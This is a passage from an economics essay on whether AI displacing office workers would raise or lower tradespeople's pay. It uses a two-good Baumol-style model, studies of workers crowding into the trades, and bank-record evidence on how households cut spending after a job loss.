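By the same rule, though, pessimists who predict both very fast growth and mass unemployment should be able to explain what all the new capacity is for. The labor economist Guy Berger points out in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) that they rarely do. He expects painful changes in many jobs, but he doesn't expect unemployment to stay as high as it was in 2009–2013 for even longer.

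Flight accepts that owners spend less of each dollar than workers do, but says they still spend some of it, since companies can reinvest profits or pay them out, and governments can tax them. He thinks a lasting slump would happen only if companies adopted AI much faster, AI replaced nearly all labor, governments did nothing, investment absorbed hardly any of the savings, and computing power grew without limit.

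This list makes a slump look less likely than it is. In Imas's simplest model, which leaves out investment, output falls at Citrini's labor share of 46 percent, long before AI replaces nearly all labor. Therefore, investment and government policy are the conditions that matter most.

Flight also doubts that automation will happen quickly. In early 2026, daily use of AI at work was stable, and job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before. If companies automated fast, they would bid up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago also expects slow adoption outside a few sectors such as software. Companies could have automated telephone exchanges in the 1920s, he notes, but human operators kept working for decades. A slow pace would give families time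 to adjust, but it would also delay any gain for the trades.

In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, economics writer Noah Smith separates two claims that Citrini combines, that AI will wipe out particular jobs and businesses and that this will crash the whole economy. He takes no position on job losses. He objects to the crash prediction because Citrini has no explicit model, so readers cannot see why its economy breaks down. He can think of two ways a crash might happen, but he considers neither very likely and believes governments would know how to respond. The distinction matters for the trades because a remodeler in Seattle could lose half her clients because of AI even if the American economy as a whole did well.

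Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI discusses tradespeople in the most detail. He thinks that even if the technology developed as Citrini describes, the economic collapse would need "extreme and improbable conditions" (Claims Journal (2026)). Landymore's *If AI Causes an Office Job Wipeout, It'll Cause Huge Problems* quotes the part of his note on blue-collar workers. Guha concedes that some would lose customers and that others would face competition from displaced office workers. But he expects workers with distinct skills to gain, because their work complements AI. When the AI part of a product gets much cheaper, people want more of the product, and each unit still needs human work. Since these workers' own productivity would rise slowly, their relative pay would rise a lot, and Guha says they "certainly would consume."

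How much this helps depends on how much of a job's price comes from work AI can do. Suppose design, permits and paperwork make up $2,000 of a $20,000 bathroom remodel. If AI did all of that for free, the price would fall by only 10 percent, which would bring in some new customers but not many. The effect is stronger where AI itself creates work for the trades. Citadel counted about 2,800 planned American data centers in February and credited them with a pickup in construction hiring. According to Semafor, Meta, Nvidia and BlackRock are now courting blue-collar workers, partly because the AI build-out depends on electricians, plumbers and pipe fitters.

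### The Baumol effect

Guha's prediction about relative pay is a version of the Baumol effect, also called Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol asked why concerts kept getting more expensive. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour. Factories can therefore raise wages without raising prices. Orchestras have to raise wages too, or musicians will leave for better jobs, and they must charge more to cover the cost. Over time, work that machines can't speed up becomes more expensive relative to everything else.

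Something similar happened after farms mechanized. Imas recounts in *What will be scarce?* that about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. People eat more now but spend a smaller share of their income on food. Spending and workers moved to manufacturing and later to services.

Baumol's musicians got raises because factory owners wanted to hire them. But if AI replaces office workers, office employers will not be competing to hire plumbers, and office pay may even fall. The trades can then gain only through customers who save money on knowledge work and want more of what is still scarce.

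The size of that gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. A value below one means they mostly need both goods. More legal advice cannot make up for a missing roof, so a value below one seems plausible for the trades.

### A model with two goods

A small model shows how tradespeople can gain while most office workers lose their jobs. The economy makes knowledge output, A, which covers everything that office workers or AI can produce, and trade output, T, which is one unit per tradesperson. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total real income U is

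U = 1 / (0.64/A + 0.04/T)

A tradesperson earns whatever one more unit of trade work adds to U. Differentiating U with respect to T gives 0.04 × U²/T², so

real trade wage = (0.2 × U/T)²

At the start, 80 knowledge workers make 80 units and 20 tradespeople make 20. Since 0.64/80 + 0.04/20 = 0.01, U is 100 and the trade wage is (0.2 × 100/20)² = 1. Knowledge workers also earn 1 each.

Suppose AI raises knowledge output to 120, while 60 of the 80 knowledge workers lose their jobs and none enters a trade. The sum in the formula becomes 0.00733, U rises to about 136 and the trade wage rises to about 1.86. For the income left after trade wages, assume that each of the 20 remaining knowledge workers still makes one unit and earns its price, and that the owners of the AI collect everything else. The table also includes a case in which AI replaces the 60 workers without raising knowledge output.

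| | Before AI | 60 jobs lost, same output | 60 jobs lost, output up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge output (A) | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Total real income (U) | 100 | 100 | 136 |
| Price of a unit of knowledge output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Trade wage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Income of 20 tradespeople | 20 | 20 | 37 |
| Income of knowledge workers | 80 | 20 | 17 |
| Income of AI owners | 0 | 60 | 83 |
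| Trades' share of spending | 20% | 20% | 27% |

Tradespeople earn 86 percent more in the last column, although total wages fall from 100 to 54 and 60 people have no income. They gain because knowledge output rises while the amount of trade work stays the same. They gain nothing in the middle column because knowledge output doesn't rise there.

In the formula, the trade wage depends only on total real income per tradesperson (U/T), so it rises whenever that ratio rises, no matter who receives the income. The wage also rises at other elasticities, but by a different amount. With an elasticity of 1, the same automation would raise the trade wage by 38 percent and leave the trades' share of spending at 20 percent.

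The model assumes that people spend all their income, so Sismondi's objection does not apply to it. If owners leave money idle, firms can't sell all 120 units of knowledge output. If firms sell only 80, the trade wage falls back to 1, and if they sell fewer, tradespeople end up poorer than they started.

The model also assumes that owners buy the same mix of goods as workers, which matters even if owners spend all their income. In the last case, if knowledge output sells at 1, the 40 people still working would earn 40 and spend a fifth of it, 8, on trade work. The tradespeople produce 20, so to keep the trade wage at 1, owners would have to buy the other 12 out of an income of 100. If owners spent less than 12 cents of each dollar on trade work, tradespeople would be worse off than before AI. Buyers spent 20 cents of each dollar on trade work before AI, so owners could spend a much smaller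 share, down to 12 cents, without hurting the trades.

Finally, nobody in the model switches into a trade, so T stays at 20. If displaced workers took up trades, T would rise and the trade wage could fall even as the country got richer. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, reach a similar conclusion with a much fuller model, where how much occupations gain or lose relative to each other depends on how easily workers move between them.

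### What two centuries of patents suggest

History offers a partial check on the idea that AI will favor manual work. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measures which jobs new technology has replaced since the 19th century. The researchers used a language model to list the tasks of each occupation in the American census, decade by decade, and compared the wording of those tasks with summaries of about 12 million patents. They counted a task as exposed to new technology if it closely resembled the patents of its time.

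Occupations whose tasks were more exposed to technology grew more slowly. But employment held up better when technology affected only a few of an occupation's tasks, because workers could spend more time on the rest. For most of the 20th century, these effects favored office work over manual work. From 1910 to 2020, employment in professional, managerial and technical jobs grew 2.1 percent a year faster than in middle-skill manual jobs (production, transport and construction). Technology explained 43 percent of the difference.

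New technology has long been shifting from manual toward cognitive tasks. According to *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the share of technology links that involved manual tasks fell from about 88 percent in 1850 to 60 percent in 2010, while the cognitive share rose from 8 to 36 percent. Employment in occupations whose cognitive tasks were exposed to new technology tended to rise before the 1960s but has tended to fall since.

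Liu and colleagues then simulate ten years of AI. They assume that AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn, and that it is half as effective for tasks that take one to five years to learn. About a third of all tasks count as exposed. They assume that AI gets about 13 percent cheaper each year, as computers did. The table shows how demand for office occupations changes relative to middle-skill manual jobs, and how the result differs under another research team's estimate of which tasks AI can help with.

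| Occupations | Main forecast, per year | Main forecast, over ten years | With the other estimate of exposure, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | −0.59% | about −6% | −1.05% |
| Sales and professional jobs | −0.29% | about −3% | −0.82% |
| Clerical and technical jobs | −0.85% | about −8% | −1.12% |

These changes are modest. Even the larger estimates only partly undo the advantage that offices gained over a century, though the shift would be bigger if AI gets cheaper faster than computers did. The estimates also describe relative demand. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), an article from Seegmiller's university, explains that blue-collar jobs may become a larger share of the remaining jobs without increasing in number. The forecast could be correct even if plumbers had the same number of customers or fewer.

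The forecast covers the trades loosely, because construction is one of three manual groups in the comparison, alongside factory and transport workers. Liu and colleagues also assume a single consumer good and no shortage of demand, so their model leaves out the problem that worries Citrini. They warn that income from owning AI could increase inequality even if pay differences between jobs shrink, and that older workers have suffered most from past shifts.

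The Baumol effect plays no part in their result. They assume that firms substitute one occupation's work for another's with an elasticity of 1.34, so cheaper office work attracts a larger share of spending. Manual jobs gain because AI replaces office workers in office tasks. In the two-good model, an elasticity of 1.34 would shrink the rise in the trade wage from 86 to 28 percent. The two elasticities measure somewhat different things, since theirs describes firms combining workers and the two-good model's describes people buying finished goods, but the drop shows how much the optimistic case depends on a low elasticity.

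Lukas Althoff, an economist at Stanford, also expects lower-skilled workers to gain most from AI, at least 15 to 45 percent over a lifetime. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, he expects AI to make tasks simpler, so these workers can move into better-paid jobs. That would help a warehouse worker who wants to become an electrician, but existing electricians may face more competition.

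### What stays scarce

Imas doubts that human work will survive only where it is hard to automate. In his essay on scarcity he describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. Starbucks could automate coffee almost completely and tried running its cafes with fewer people, but it is now hiring more baristas because customers stay longer when the service feels personal. Imas expects spending to move toward this sector as machines make everything else cheap. The industries he has in mind, including education, care and hospitality, already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

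He supports this with experiments. In one, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that others could not get it. In another, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints but only 21 percent to the value of AI-generated ones, apparently because buyers assume AI can always make another.

His list of durable jobs includes nurses, teachers, tailors and personal chefs, but not plumbers. Leaving them out seems right, because few people would pay extra to know that a human soldered the pipe behind the wall, and most would accept a cheaper robot that did it equally well. A carpenter who builds staircases to order may belong in the relational sector, but most repair work is scarce only because machines can't do it yet. The Baumol effect protects plumbers until machines can do their work.

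Imas also relies on a study of how economies change as they grow, in which rising incomes account for more than 75 percent of the shift between sectors and changing prices for only about a quarter. The two-good model leaves out this effect of income, because its buyers change their mix of purchases only when prices change. The omission may not matter much for home improvement. The top fifth of American households accounts for about half of that spending, close to its share of income, so demand for remodelers should grow roughly in step with income. Spending on restaurants, entertainment and education rises more as people get richer.

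The economist Philip Trammell objects, in a comment on the essay, that technology also creates new things to buy. He argues that rich people have always spent more on human performers than poor people have, and we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, yet performers still receive almost none of our spending. The money went to new machine-made products instead. Imas replies that performers are too narrow an example, since care, teaching and hospitality are already large industries. Trammell's argument seems more relevant to the trades, because owners may spend their money on products that don't exist yet instead of a second kitchen.

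## The view that displaced workers will crowd into the trades

In the two-good model, tradespeople get an 86 percent raise only because none of the 60 displaced knowledge workers takes up a trade. Some probably would retrain, since trade work pays 1.86 and the remaining knowledge jobs pay 0.83. Economists use the term crowding for the fall in an occupation's pay when displaced workers enter it. On this view, new competitors threaten plumbers' pay more than lost customers do.

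If 10 of the 60 displaced workers become tradespeople, T rises from 20 to 30. AI still raises knowledge output to 120, so the sum in the formula is 0.64/120 + 0.04/30 = 0.00667 and total real income is 150. The trade wage is (0.2 × 150/30)² = 1.00, the same as before AI. If 20 enter instead, total income is about 158 and the trade wage falls to 0.62.

| | Nobody enters (T = 20) | 10 enter (T = 30) | 20 enter (T = 40) |
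|---|---|---|---|
| Total real income (U) | 136 | 150 | 158 |
| Trade wage | 1.86 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Income of all tradespeople | 37 | 30 | 25 |
| Income of the 20 remaining knowledge workers | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| Income of AI owners | 83 | 100 | 111 |
| People without work | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Total income rises with each group of newcomers because more people are working, but the income of the AI's owners rises by more. From the first column to the last, total income grows by 22 and owners' income by 28, while the combined pay of everyone with a job falls from 54 to 47. Owners gain because cheaper trade work raises the relative price of knowledge output, and they sell 100 of the 120 units of knowledge output. The original 20 tradespeople do worst, with their combined pay falling from 37 when nobody enters to about 12 when 20 people do.

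Ten newcomers cancel the gain in the trade wage whatever the elasticity of substitution, because AI has raised knowledge output by half, ten newcomers raise trade output by half, and neither becomes scarcer relative to the other. With fewer or more newcomers, the elasticity matters. If it were 1 instead of 0.5, the trade wage would be 1.38 with no newcomers and 0.79 with 20. A low elasticity helps the optimists' case, but it also makes crowding more damaging.

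The model does not determine how many people would enter the trades. They would presumably stop entering once trade pay, after the cost of training, was no better than what they could earn elsewhere. With 40 people still out of work in the last column, the trade wage could fall well below 0.62 before that happened. If all 60 entered, the wage would be 0.18, though licensing rules and long apprenticeships would keep many of them out.

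### How competition spreads from one job to another

Something similar may have happened after the technology boom ended in 2000. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that demand for cognitive work began to fall around that year after growing for decades. Highly skilled workers took less demanding jobs, displacing people with less education. They say this was already happening before the 2008 financial crisis and only became more obvious afterwards.

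Their work concerns less skilled jobs in general, not the trades, but it suggests how the trades could become crowded even if no knowledge workers move directly into them. A laid-off analyst takes a job managing a store. The person who would have managed the store drives a delivery van instead, and the person who would have driven the van applies to a roofing company.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this a ripple effect. They model the economy as a list of tasks, each done by whichever group of workers, or whichever machine, can do it most cheaply. When machines take over a group's tasks, its pay falls until it can win tasks from other groups, whose pay then falls too. Say a claims adjuster earns $40 an hour and a builder's estimator earns $32. Software takes over claims, the adjuster offers to do estimates for $28, and the builder hires her instead. The estimator, who used to be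 a carpenter, goes back to carpentry. The adjuster loses less than she would have without the estimating job, and carpenters bear part of her loss. The more tasks two groups can both do, the more of the loss they share.

A comparison between occupations, like Apollo's, can hide ripple effects such as losses from crowding, just as it can hide gains from richer customers. If exposed workers push down other people's pay, the gap between the two groups narrows and the technology looks less harmful than it is. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) argue more generally that simple comparisons ignore economy-wide effects, and explain how to estimate them with a full model.

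Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a much better outcome for workers whom AI can't replace. Their model has three kinds of worker: those whose tasks AI can do, those who help build AI, and everyone else, such as nurses and teachers. Tradespeople would belong in the third group, which receives a fixed share of total output, so its pay rises in proportion to GDP. Workers whose tasks AI can do earn less and move into jobs such as training and checking AI systems.

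But the third group's gains depend on nobody joining it, because the model fixes the number of workers of each kind. If GDP rose 10 percent and the group grew 20 percent, the same share of output would be split among more people, and each would earn about 8 percent less. Whether displaced workers can become tradespeople therefore matters as much for the trades as how much AI adds to GDP.

### How many newcomers it would take

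The trades employ far fewer people than office work, so a small share of office workers could crowd them by moving in. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group*, the United States had 14.1 million jobs in the trades in 2024, with 7.6 million in construction and extraction and 6.5 million in installation, maintenance and repair. Management, business and finance, computing, engineering, law and office support together had 53.7 million.

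| | 5 percent more tradespeople | 10 percent more tradespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers needed | 703,000 | 1.4 million |
| As a share of 53.7 million office jobs | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| As a share of 31.9 million white-collar jobs (the Burning Glass count) | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| As a share of 19.3 million office-support jobs | 3.6% | 7.3% |

A 5 percent increase in tradespeople would thus require about one office worker in 76 to switch. In the version of the two-good model where AI replaces knowledge workers without raising output, that increase would lower the trade wage by about 8 percent, and a 10 percent increase would lower it by 14 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the declines would be about half as large.

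These counts are too broad for the skilled trades, since they include construction laborers, oil and gas workers and highway crews. Under a narrower definition, it would take fewer displaced workers to crowd the trades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 757,220 electricians and 670,090 carpenters on payrolls in May 2025, excluding the self-employed. Adding 10 percent to both occupations would take 143,000 people, fewer than 3 in every 1,000 office workers.

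Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by a number of workers equal to about 5 percent of the broad group of trades. But the decline came mostly from slower hiring, so few office workers can have moved into the trades because of it.

The effect on pay depends on how quickly displaced workers enter the trades, as well as how many do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 587,000 openings a year in construction and extraction over the coming decade, partly from growth and partly to replace people who leave for good. A 10 percent increase in that workforce would be about 757,000 people, or 15 months' worth of openings. If they all arrived within a year or two, contractors could not absorb them at current pay. Spread over ten years, they would add about 76,000 workers a year, and many could fill jobs left by retiring tradespeople.

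When a displaced office worker fills one of those openings instead of a school leaver, the number of tradespeople does not rise and their pay need not fall. The school leaver loses out and must look elsewhere, as in the account by Beaudry and colleagues. A study of only established electricians' pay would not show this loss.

Official projections can't settle how likely displaced workers are to crowd into the trades. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, about the number of workers the trades would need to grow by 5 percent. That decline would be slow, and retirement would account for part of it. The agency assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections include a job for everyone by design. It also assumes that technology will advance at about its past pace, and warns that its methods would probably fail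 if progress were much faster.

### Whether AI guidance makes the trades easier to enter

A displaced lawyer would need time to learn to wire a house. AI could shorten that time by giving novices instructions, which would affect the pay of people who already have the skill.

In their lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2024) explain pay by how many other people could do the job. They compare crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, but the median guard earns $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380. Most adults could learn the guard's job quickly, while few could ever do the controller's.

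The effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson (2025) predict in *Expertise* that when automation removes the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. When it removes the hard parts, they predict that more people qualify, pay falls and employment can grow. They find both patterns in past American data.

A heating technician diagnoses faults, replaces parts and writes quotes. If AI writes the quotes, she spends more of her day on diagnosis, and a novice is no closer to replacing her. If AI diagnoses the fault from a photo and a recording of the noise, then tells the worker which part to swap, her employer can send someone with a month's training instead. Employers have some say in which of these happens. According to an MIT Sloan article on Autor and Thompson's research, firms can use automation to build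 specialized, high-value jobs or to open existing jobs to more people.

Diagnosis is only part of most trades, though. AI can tell a novice where to run a cable but can't give him the practice to pull it through a finished wall without damage. AI guidance therefore probably threatens technicians who mostly find faults more than it threatens carpenters or tile setters.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, try to measure the effect across the whole economy. They had language models rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations requires, then rate the tasks again assuming the worker has a capable AI assistant. They used the difference to estimate how many more workers would qualify for each occupation, and also estimated how much time AI would save in it. A larger supply of qualified workers pushes pay down, while time savings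 tend to push it up. They call this a "productivity–scarcity race".

In their main results, wage gaps between occupations widen. Easier entry narrows the gaps, but not by enough to offset the productivity gains at the top, where so few people are close to qualifying that even good AI help brings in little competition. In an extended version that includes the time and cost of retraining, easier entry on its own reduces wage inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, with about 80 percent of the effect arriving within nine years.

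Workers in this model mostly move in the opposite direction from the one tradespeople fear. AI makes high-paid office occupations easier to enter, so workers leave low-wage service jobs for them, and the resulting shortage of service workers raises their pay a little. A young person who might have become a roofer could become a paralegal instead. But workers in the model change jobs because better ones open up, not because AI has taken theirs. The result therefore depends on continued strong demand for office workers such as paralegals, which the crowding view assumes will fall.

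Hosseini and Lichtinger concede that the language models' ratings are hard to check, but they cite some outside support. Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job postings in 39 countries after ChatGPT's release and found that advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job needed, but not where automation lowered it.

AI guidance also makes experienced tradespeople faster, which is the usual counterargument. An electrician who can check the code in seconds and leave the invoices to software finishes more jobs in a week. This helps the first electricians to do it, but when all of them speed up, the price of electrical work falls, and their pay rises only if customers then buy a lot more of it.

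If the 20 tradespeople in the two-good model each do 10 percent more work and nobody new enters, an elasticity of 0.5 means that the price of trade work falls by 13 percent and their pay falls from 1.86 to 1.78. With the elasticity of 1.34 that Liu and colleagues use, tradespeople's pay rises from 1.28 to 1.33. Real customers probably behave in both ways, depending on the job. A burst pipe needs only one repair however quickly plumbers work, but a cheaper bathroom remodel might persuade a family that had put it off. Guidance may therefore do more for remodelers' pay than for repair plumbers', even before anyone new enters.

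All of this assumes that some human skill stays valuable. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider two futures. In one, new kinds of expert work replace the old, and the main problem is getting people through the transition. In the other, cheaper and more capable machines remove the economic value of human expertise, so most adults can no longer earn much by working. Displaced workers could crowd into the trades only in the first future or early in the second, before robots can also do manual work.

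### Why one group of economists would tax AI and subsidize manual work

In a theoretical paper, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude that governments should start taxing AI, and subsidizing manual work and ordinary machinery, when office workers begin to consider manual jobs. Before that, they recommend the reverse, with subsidies for AI.

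The reasoning is that redistribution is limited because a government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. Suppose a plumber works 40 hours a week at $40 an hour, earning $1,600, while an accountant earns $60 an hour. If the government taxes accountants to top up the incomes of people earning $1,600, an accountant could cut her week to about 27 hours, earn $1,600 and collect the top-up herself. The bigger the pay gap, the easier this is. By assumption, AI narrows the gap because it competes more with office work than with manual work. If it lowered the accountant's pay to $50 an hour, she would need to work 32 hours to earn $1,600. AI therefore makes redistribution easier, so a small subsidy for AI is worthwhile.

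Now suppose AI pushes the accountant's pay down to $30 an hour, or $1,200 a week. The top-up should go to her, but the plumber could get it by working 30 hours. If AI lowered her pay further, he could qualify with even fewer hours. The government therefore wants to keep office pay up, and taxing AI does that. A universal basic income would not change this conclusion, because everyone would receive it whatever they earned.

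Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when office workers start considering manual jobs. In their equations, the reversal comes when manual workers are tempted to pass as office workers, as one would expect once office pay falls below manual pay. The two moments may come close together, but the model can't show anyone crowding into a trade, because each worker is permanently either a cognitive or a manual type. They also don't estimate how large the tax should be.

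The subsidy for manual work would not protect tradespeople from competition, either. In the model, it helps by encouraging more manual work, which lowers the market wage for that work toward office pay. The tax on AI might do more for an established plumber, because better office pay would give accountants less reason to move into the trades.

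## How far households cut spending after losing a well-paid job

Displaced professionals can hurt tradespeople by hiring them less, even before any of them considers learning a trade. Citrini expects them to spend as usual for two or three quarters and then cut deeply. Optimists such as Flight can accept that, as long as other buyers take their place. Economists have measured how household spending changes after a job loss, mostly from bank records and mostly for people on ordinary pay, so the results need some adjusting for someone who earned $180,000.

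### Spending after a job loss

The most detailed American figures come from Ganong and Noel's *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (2019). They followed 182,000 households that banked with Chase and received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. Their main measure covers everyday purchases such as groceries, fuel and restaurant meals. This spending fell 6 percent when the job ended and then by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. It fell another 12 percent when benefits ran out, usually after six months.

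The second drop is surprising. People know when their benefits will end, so they could cut back a little each month, but average spending still fell sharply when they ended. In the model that best fits the data, about a quarter of people are so impatient that they spend nearly all their income, while the rest cut back gradually.

Ganong and Noel also split spending into 27 categories for the 27,740 households that used up their benefits. The table shows average monthly spending, in dollars, for a few of these categories.

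| Category | Before job loss | Last month of benefits | Month after benefits end | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home improvement | $49 | $47 | $37 | −24% |
| Car repair | $40 | $36 | $32 | −22% |
| Restaurants | $193 | $164 | $138 | −29% |
| Groceries | $302 | $294 | $247 | −18% |
| Installment debt, such as mortgages and car loans | $381 | $349 | $335 | −12% |
| Payments by paper check | $1,058 | $969 | $924 | −13% |

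Spending on home improvement hardly changed until benefits ended, then fell 20 percent, the largest drop of any category. Spending on car repair fell in two roughly equal steps. There is little direct evidence on the trades, and these figures are limited because, by Ganong and Noel's comparison, the bank records capture only about a quarter of the home-improvement spending that surveys find. Many homeowners probably pay contractors by check, and the records don't show what a check was for.

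Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, followed 10,002 Danes for two years after they lost a job, whether or not they found another. Government payments replaced two-thirds of the lost wages. Households then covered the rest as follows:

| How households covered the remaining loss | Share |
|---|---|
| Drawing on, or adding less to, liquid savings | 49% |
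| Spending less | 30% |
| Money from family and friends, and other income | 10% |
| A partner earning more | 7% |
| Borrowing more or repaying debt more slowly | under 5% |

Neither study singles out high earners. The average household in the Chase data had an income of about $76,000 a year. *The consumption response to unemployment* (Bonnet and colleagues, 2024), which uses French bank records, found that the fall in spending depended little on a household's income but was larger for households with few liquid assets. Income made a modest difference in the Chase data, where households with below-median incomes cut everyday spending by 42 cents for each dollar of income lost when the job ended, compared with 35 cents for the whole sample.

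### Benefits and severance

Unemployment benefits in the United States typically replace about 45 percent of pay before tax, but every state caps the payment. California paid at most $450 a week in 2025, or $1,950 a month, which is 13 percent of a $180,000 salary. Denmark is more generous to most workers, with benefits of 90 percent of pay for up to two years, but it caps them at around $3,000 a month, or 20 percent of the same salary.

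A professional who loses a job therefore loses a much larger share of income than the typical person in these studies, and there is good evidence that larger income losses lead to bigger spending cuts. In 2014 and 2015, Florida paid low benefits for only four months. Household income there fell 32 percent at the start of unemployment, compared with 19 percent in states that paid for six months. Spending also fell further at the start in Florida, and it dropped again after four months rather than six. Across the 20 states, Ganong and Noel estimate that each extra dollar of benefits raised everyday spending by 27 cents within about a month. They estimate the effect on all spending at roughly 77 cents.

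Without a cap, unemployment benefits at 45 percent of a $180,000 salary would be $6,750 a month. California's cap reduces them by $4,800. If the household cuts everyday purchases by 27 cents for each dollar of lost benefits, it would spend about $1,300 a month less than it would with uncapped benefits.

Severance pay delays the cuts. American employers have no general legal duty to pay it, so it varies widely between firms. In Denmark, white-collar workers usually get three to six months' notice, and some get sizable severance. Andersen and colleagues found that savings rose just before the job ended and fell sharply right after, so people put at least part of the money aside.

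### Savings, a partner's pay and credit

How far spending falls depends largely on liquid savings, meaning money a household can spend at once, unlike home equity or a retirement account. In a study of more than two million job losses since 2007, JPMorgan Chase found that a household's liquid savings explained much more of the spending response than the state of the economy or the local job market did. In Ganong and Noel's data, the third of households with the most assets relative to their spending cut everyday purchases by 24 cents per dollar of lost income when the job ended, while the third with the least cut them by 46 cents.

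Well-off households have more savings than others, but often not enough to last long. In 2013 the median working household had $4,900 in liquid assets, including shares and mutual funds outside retirement accounts, and the top tenth had at least $54,000. A household that spends $9,500 a month would use up $54,000 in less than six months if it had no other income. Citrini's two or three quarters is therefore a fair guess for a professional family with good savings and some severance, but too long for many others. According to JPMorgan Chase, total cash reserves grew 3 to 5 percent year over year in 2025, with the most growth among lower-income households.

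Many professionals have much more in retirement accounts. Americans who withdraw that money before age 59½ usually owe income tax and a 10 percent penalty on it, although people who leave an employer at 55 or later can often avoid the penalty. Someone who owes the penalty and 20 percent in tax would keep about $7,000 of a $10,000 withdrawal. A household might still use the account to pay its mortgage, but it would be an expensive way to pay for a new deck.

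Households cut spending much less if a partner already works. Among Chase customers with shared accounts, everyday spending fell by $94 a month at job loss if another member of the household had a job, and by $192 if nobody did. But partners rarely make up the loss by working more. In Denmark the extra 7 percent came entirely from partners who already had jobs, and the share of partners in work didn't change. Andersen and colleagues left out couples who worked for the same firm, because both could lose pay at once. If AI threatens office work in general, a lawyer married to an accountant faces a similar problem even though they have different employers.

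Unemployed people hardly use credit cards to keep up their spending. Chase cardholders in the data had on average about $10,000 of unused credit on their Chase cards when they lost their jobs, but their balances rose by only about $20 a month. High earners may have more room to borrow. According to Axios' *Spending climbs among the rich, as everyone else's debt rises, study says* (2025), people earning $120,000 and up had less credit card debt in mid-2025 than in 2019, while other groups had more. The bank records contain no evidence that high earners would use that room to remodel a kitchen.

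### The house as a reserve and as a bill

The house is the largest asset for many professional families, but it is a poor source of cash after a layoff because lenders want to see a salary. Someone who opened a home-equity credit line while employed can usually draw on it, while someone who applies after losing a job is often turned down. Danish homeowners who lost their jobs did not take out more home equity than before.

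Some Danes refinanced into mortgages with lower monthly payments, but few Americans could do that now. The rate on a new 30-year mortgage was 7.18 percent in early November 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). An owner who took out a $600,000 loan at 3 percent pays about $2,530 a month. The same loan at 7.18 percent would cost about $4,070.

The mortgage is also a fixed bill. In Citrini's scenario, displaced professionals keep paying it by cutting other spending, until their savings run out and defaults begin. The bank records support the claim that other spending falls first. When benefits ended, households cut installment debt payments by 4 percent and insurance by 3 percent, but groceries by 16 percent and home improvement by 20 percent. A family that behaves this way stops hiring remodelers well before it misses a mortgage payment.

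The second half is partly right. In a later paper, *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (2023), Ganong and Noel studied borrowers who owed more than their houses were worth. They attributed 6 percent of defaults to the fall in the house's value alone, 70 percent to a setback alone, such as a loss of income, and 24 percent to both. This fits Citrini's point that a good credit score does not protect a loan once the salary behind it is gone.

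But a displaced worker whose house is worth more than the loan can sell it rather than default. Suppose a buyer in San Francisco put 20 percent down on a $1 million house and still owes $800,000. After Citrini's 11 percent fall in prices, the house is worth $890,000, and a sale that costs 6 percent brings in about $837,000, enough to repay the loan. A second year like that would cut the proceeds to about $745,000, less than the loan. Widespread default among careful borrowers would therefore require several years of falling house prices, or a market in which nobody is buying. In Citrini's memo, delinquencies rise but stay well below their 2008 levels.

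Falling house prices can also reduce spending by neighbors who still have jobs. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi compared American counties in *What Explains the 2007–2009 Drop in Employment?* (2014). Counties where households lost more housing wealth also lost more jobs in businesses that depend on local customers, and differences in how much counties relied on construction did not explain this. These businesses were mainly shops and restaurants, and construction was a separate category, so this is evidence about local services and not about the trades. Still, people who stopped eating out because their house had lost value probably also put off renovations such as a new bathroom.

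### One household, month by month

Citrini's product manager earned $180,000 a year. Suppose she is married, her husband has no paid job, and they live in California. This example uses figures from the studies where they exist and assumed round numbers elsewhere.

- The couple take home $10,500 a month and spend $9,500.
- Of that, $4,000 goes to the mortgage, property tax and insurance, $900 to home repairs and improvements, and $4,600 to everything else. The $900 is about the average for the top fifth of homeowners.
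- They have $54,000 in liquid savings.
- She gets two months' severance at full pay, then the maximum benefit of $1,950 a month.
- In month 7 she starts a job that pays $120,000, or $7,500 a month after tax.

The example leaves out health insurance, most of which her employer used to pay for. Real savings would run down faster.

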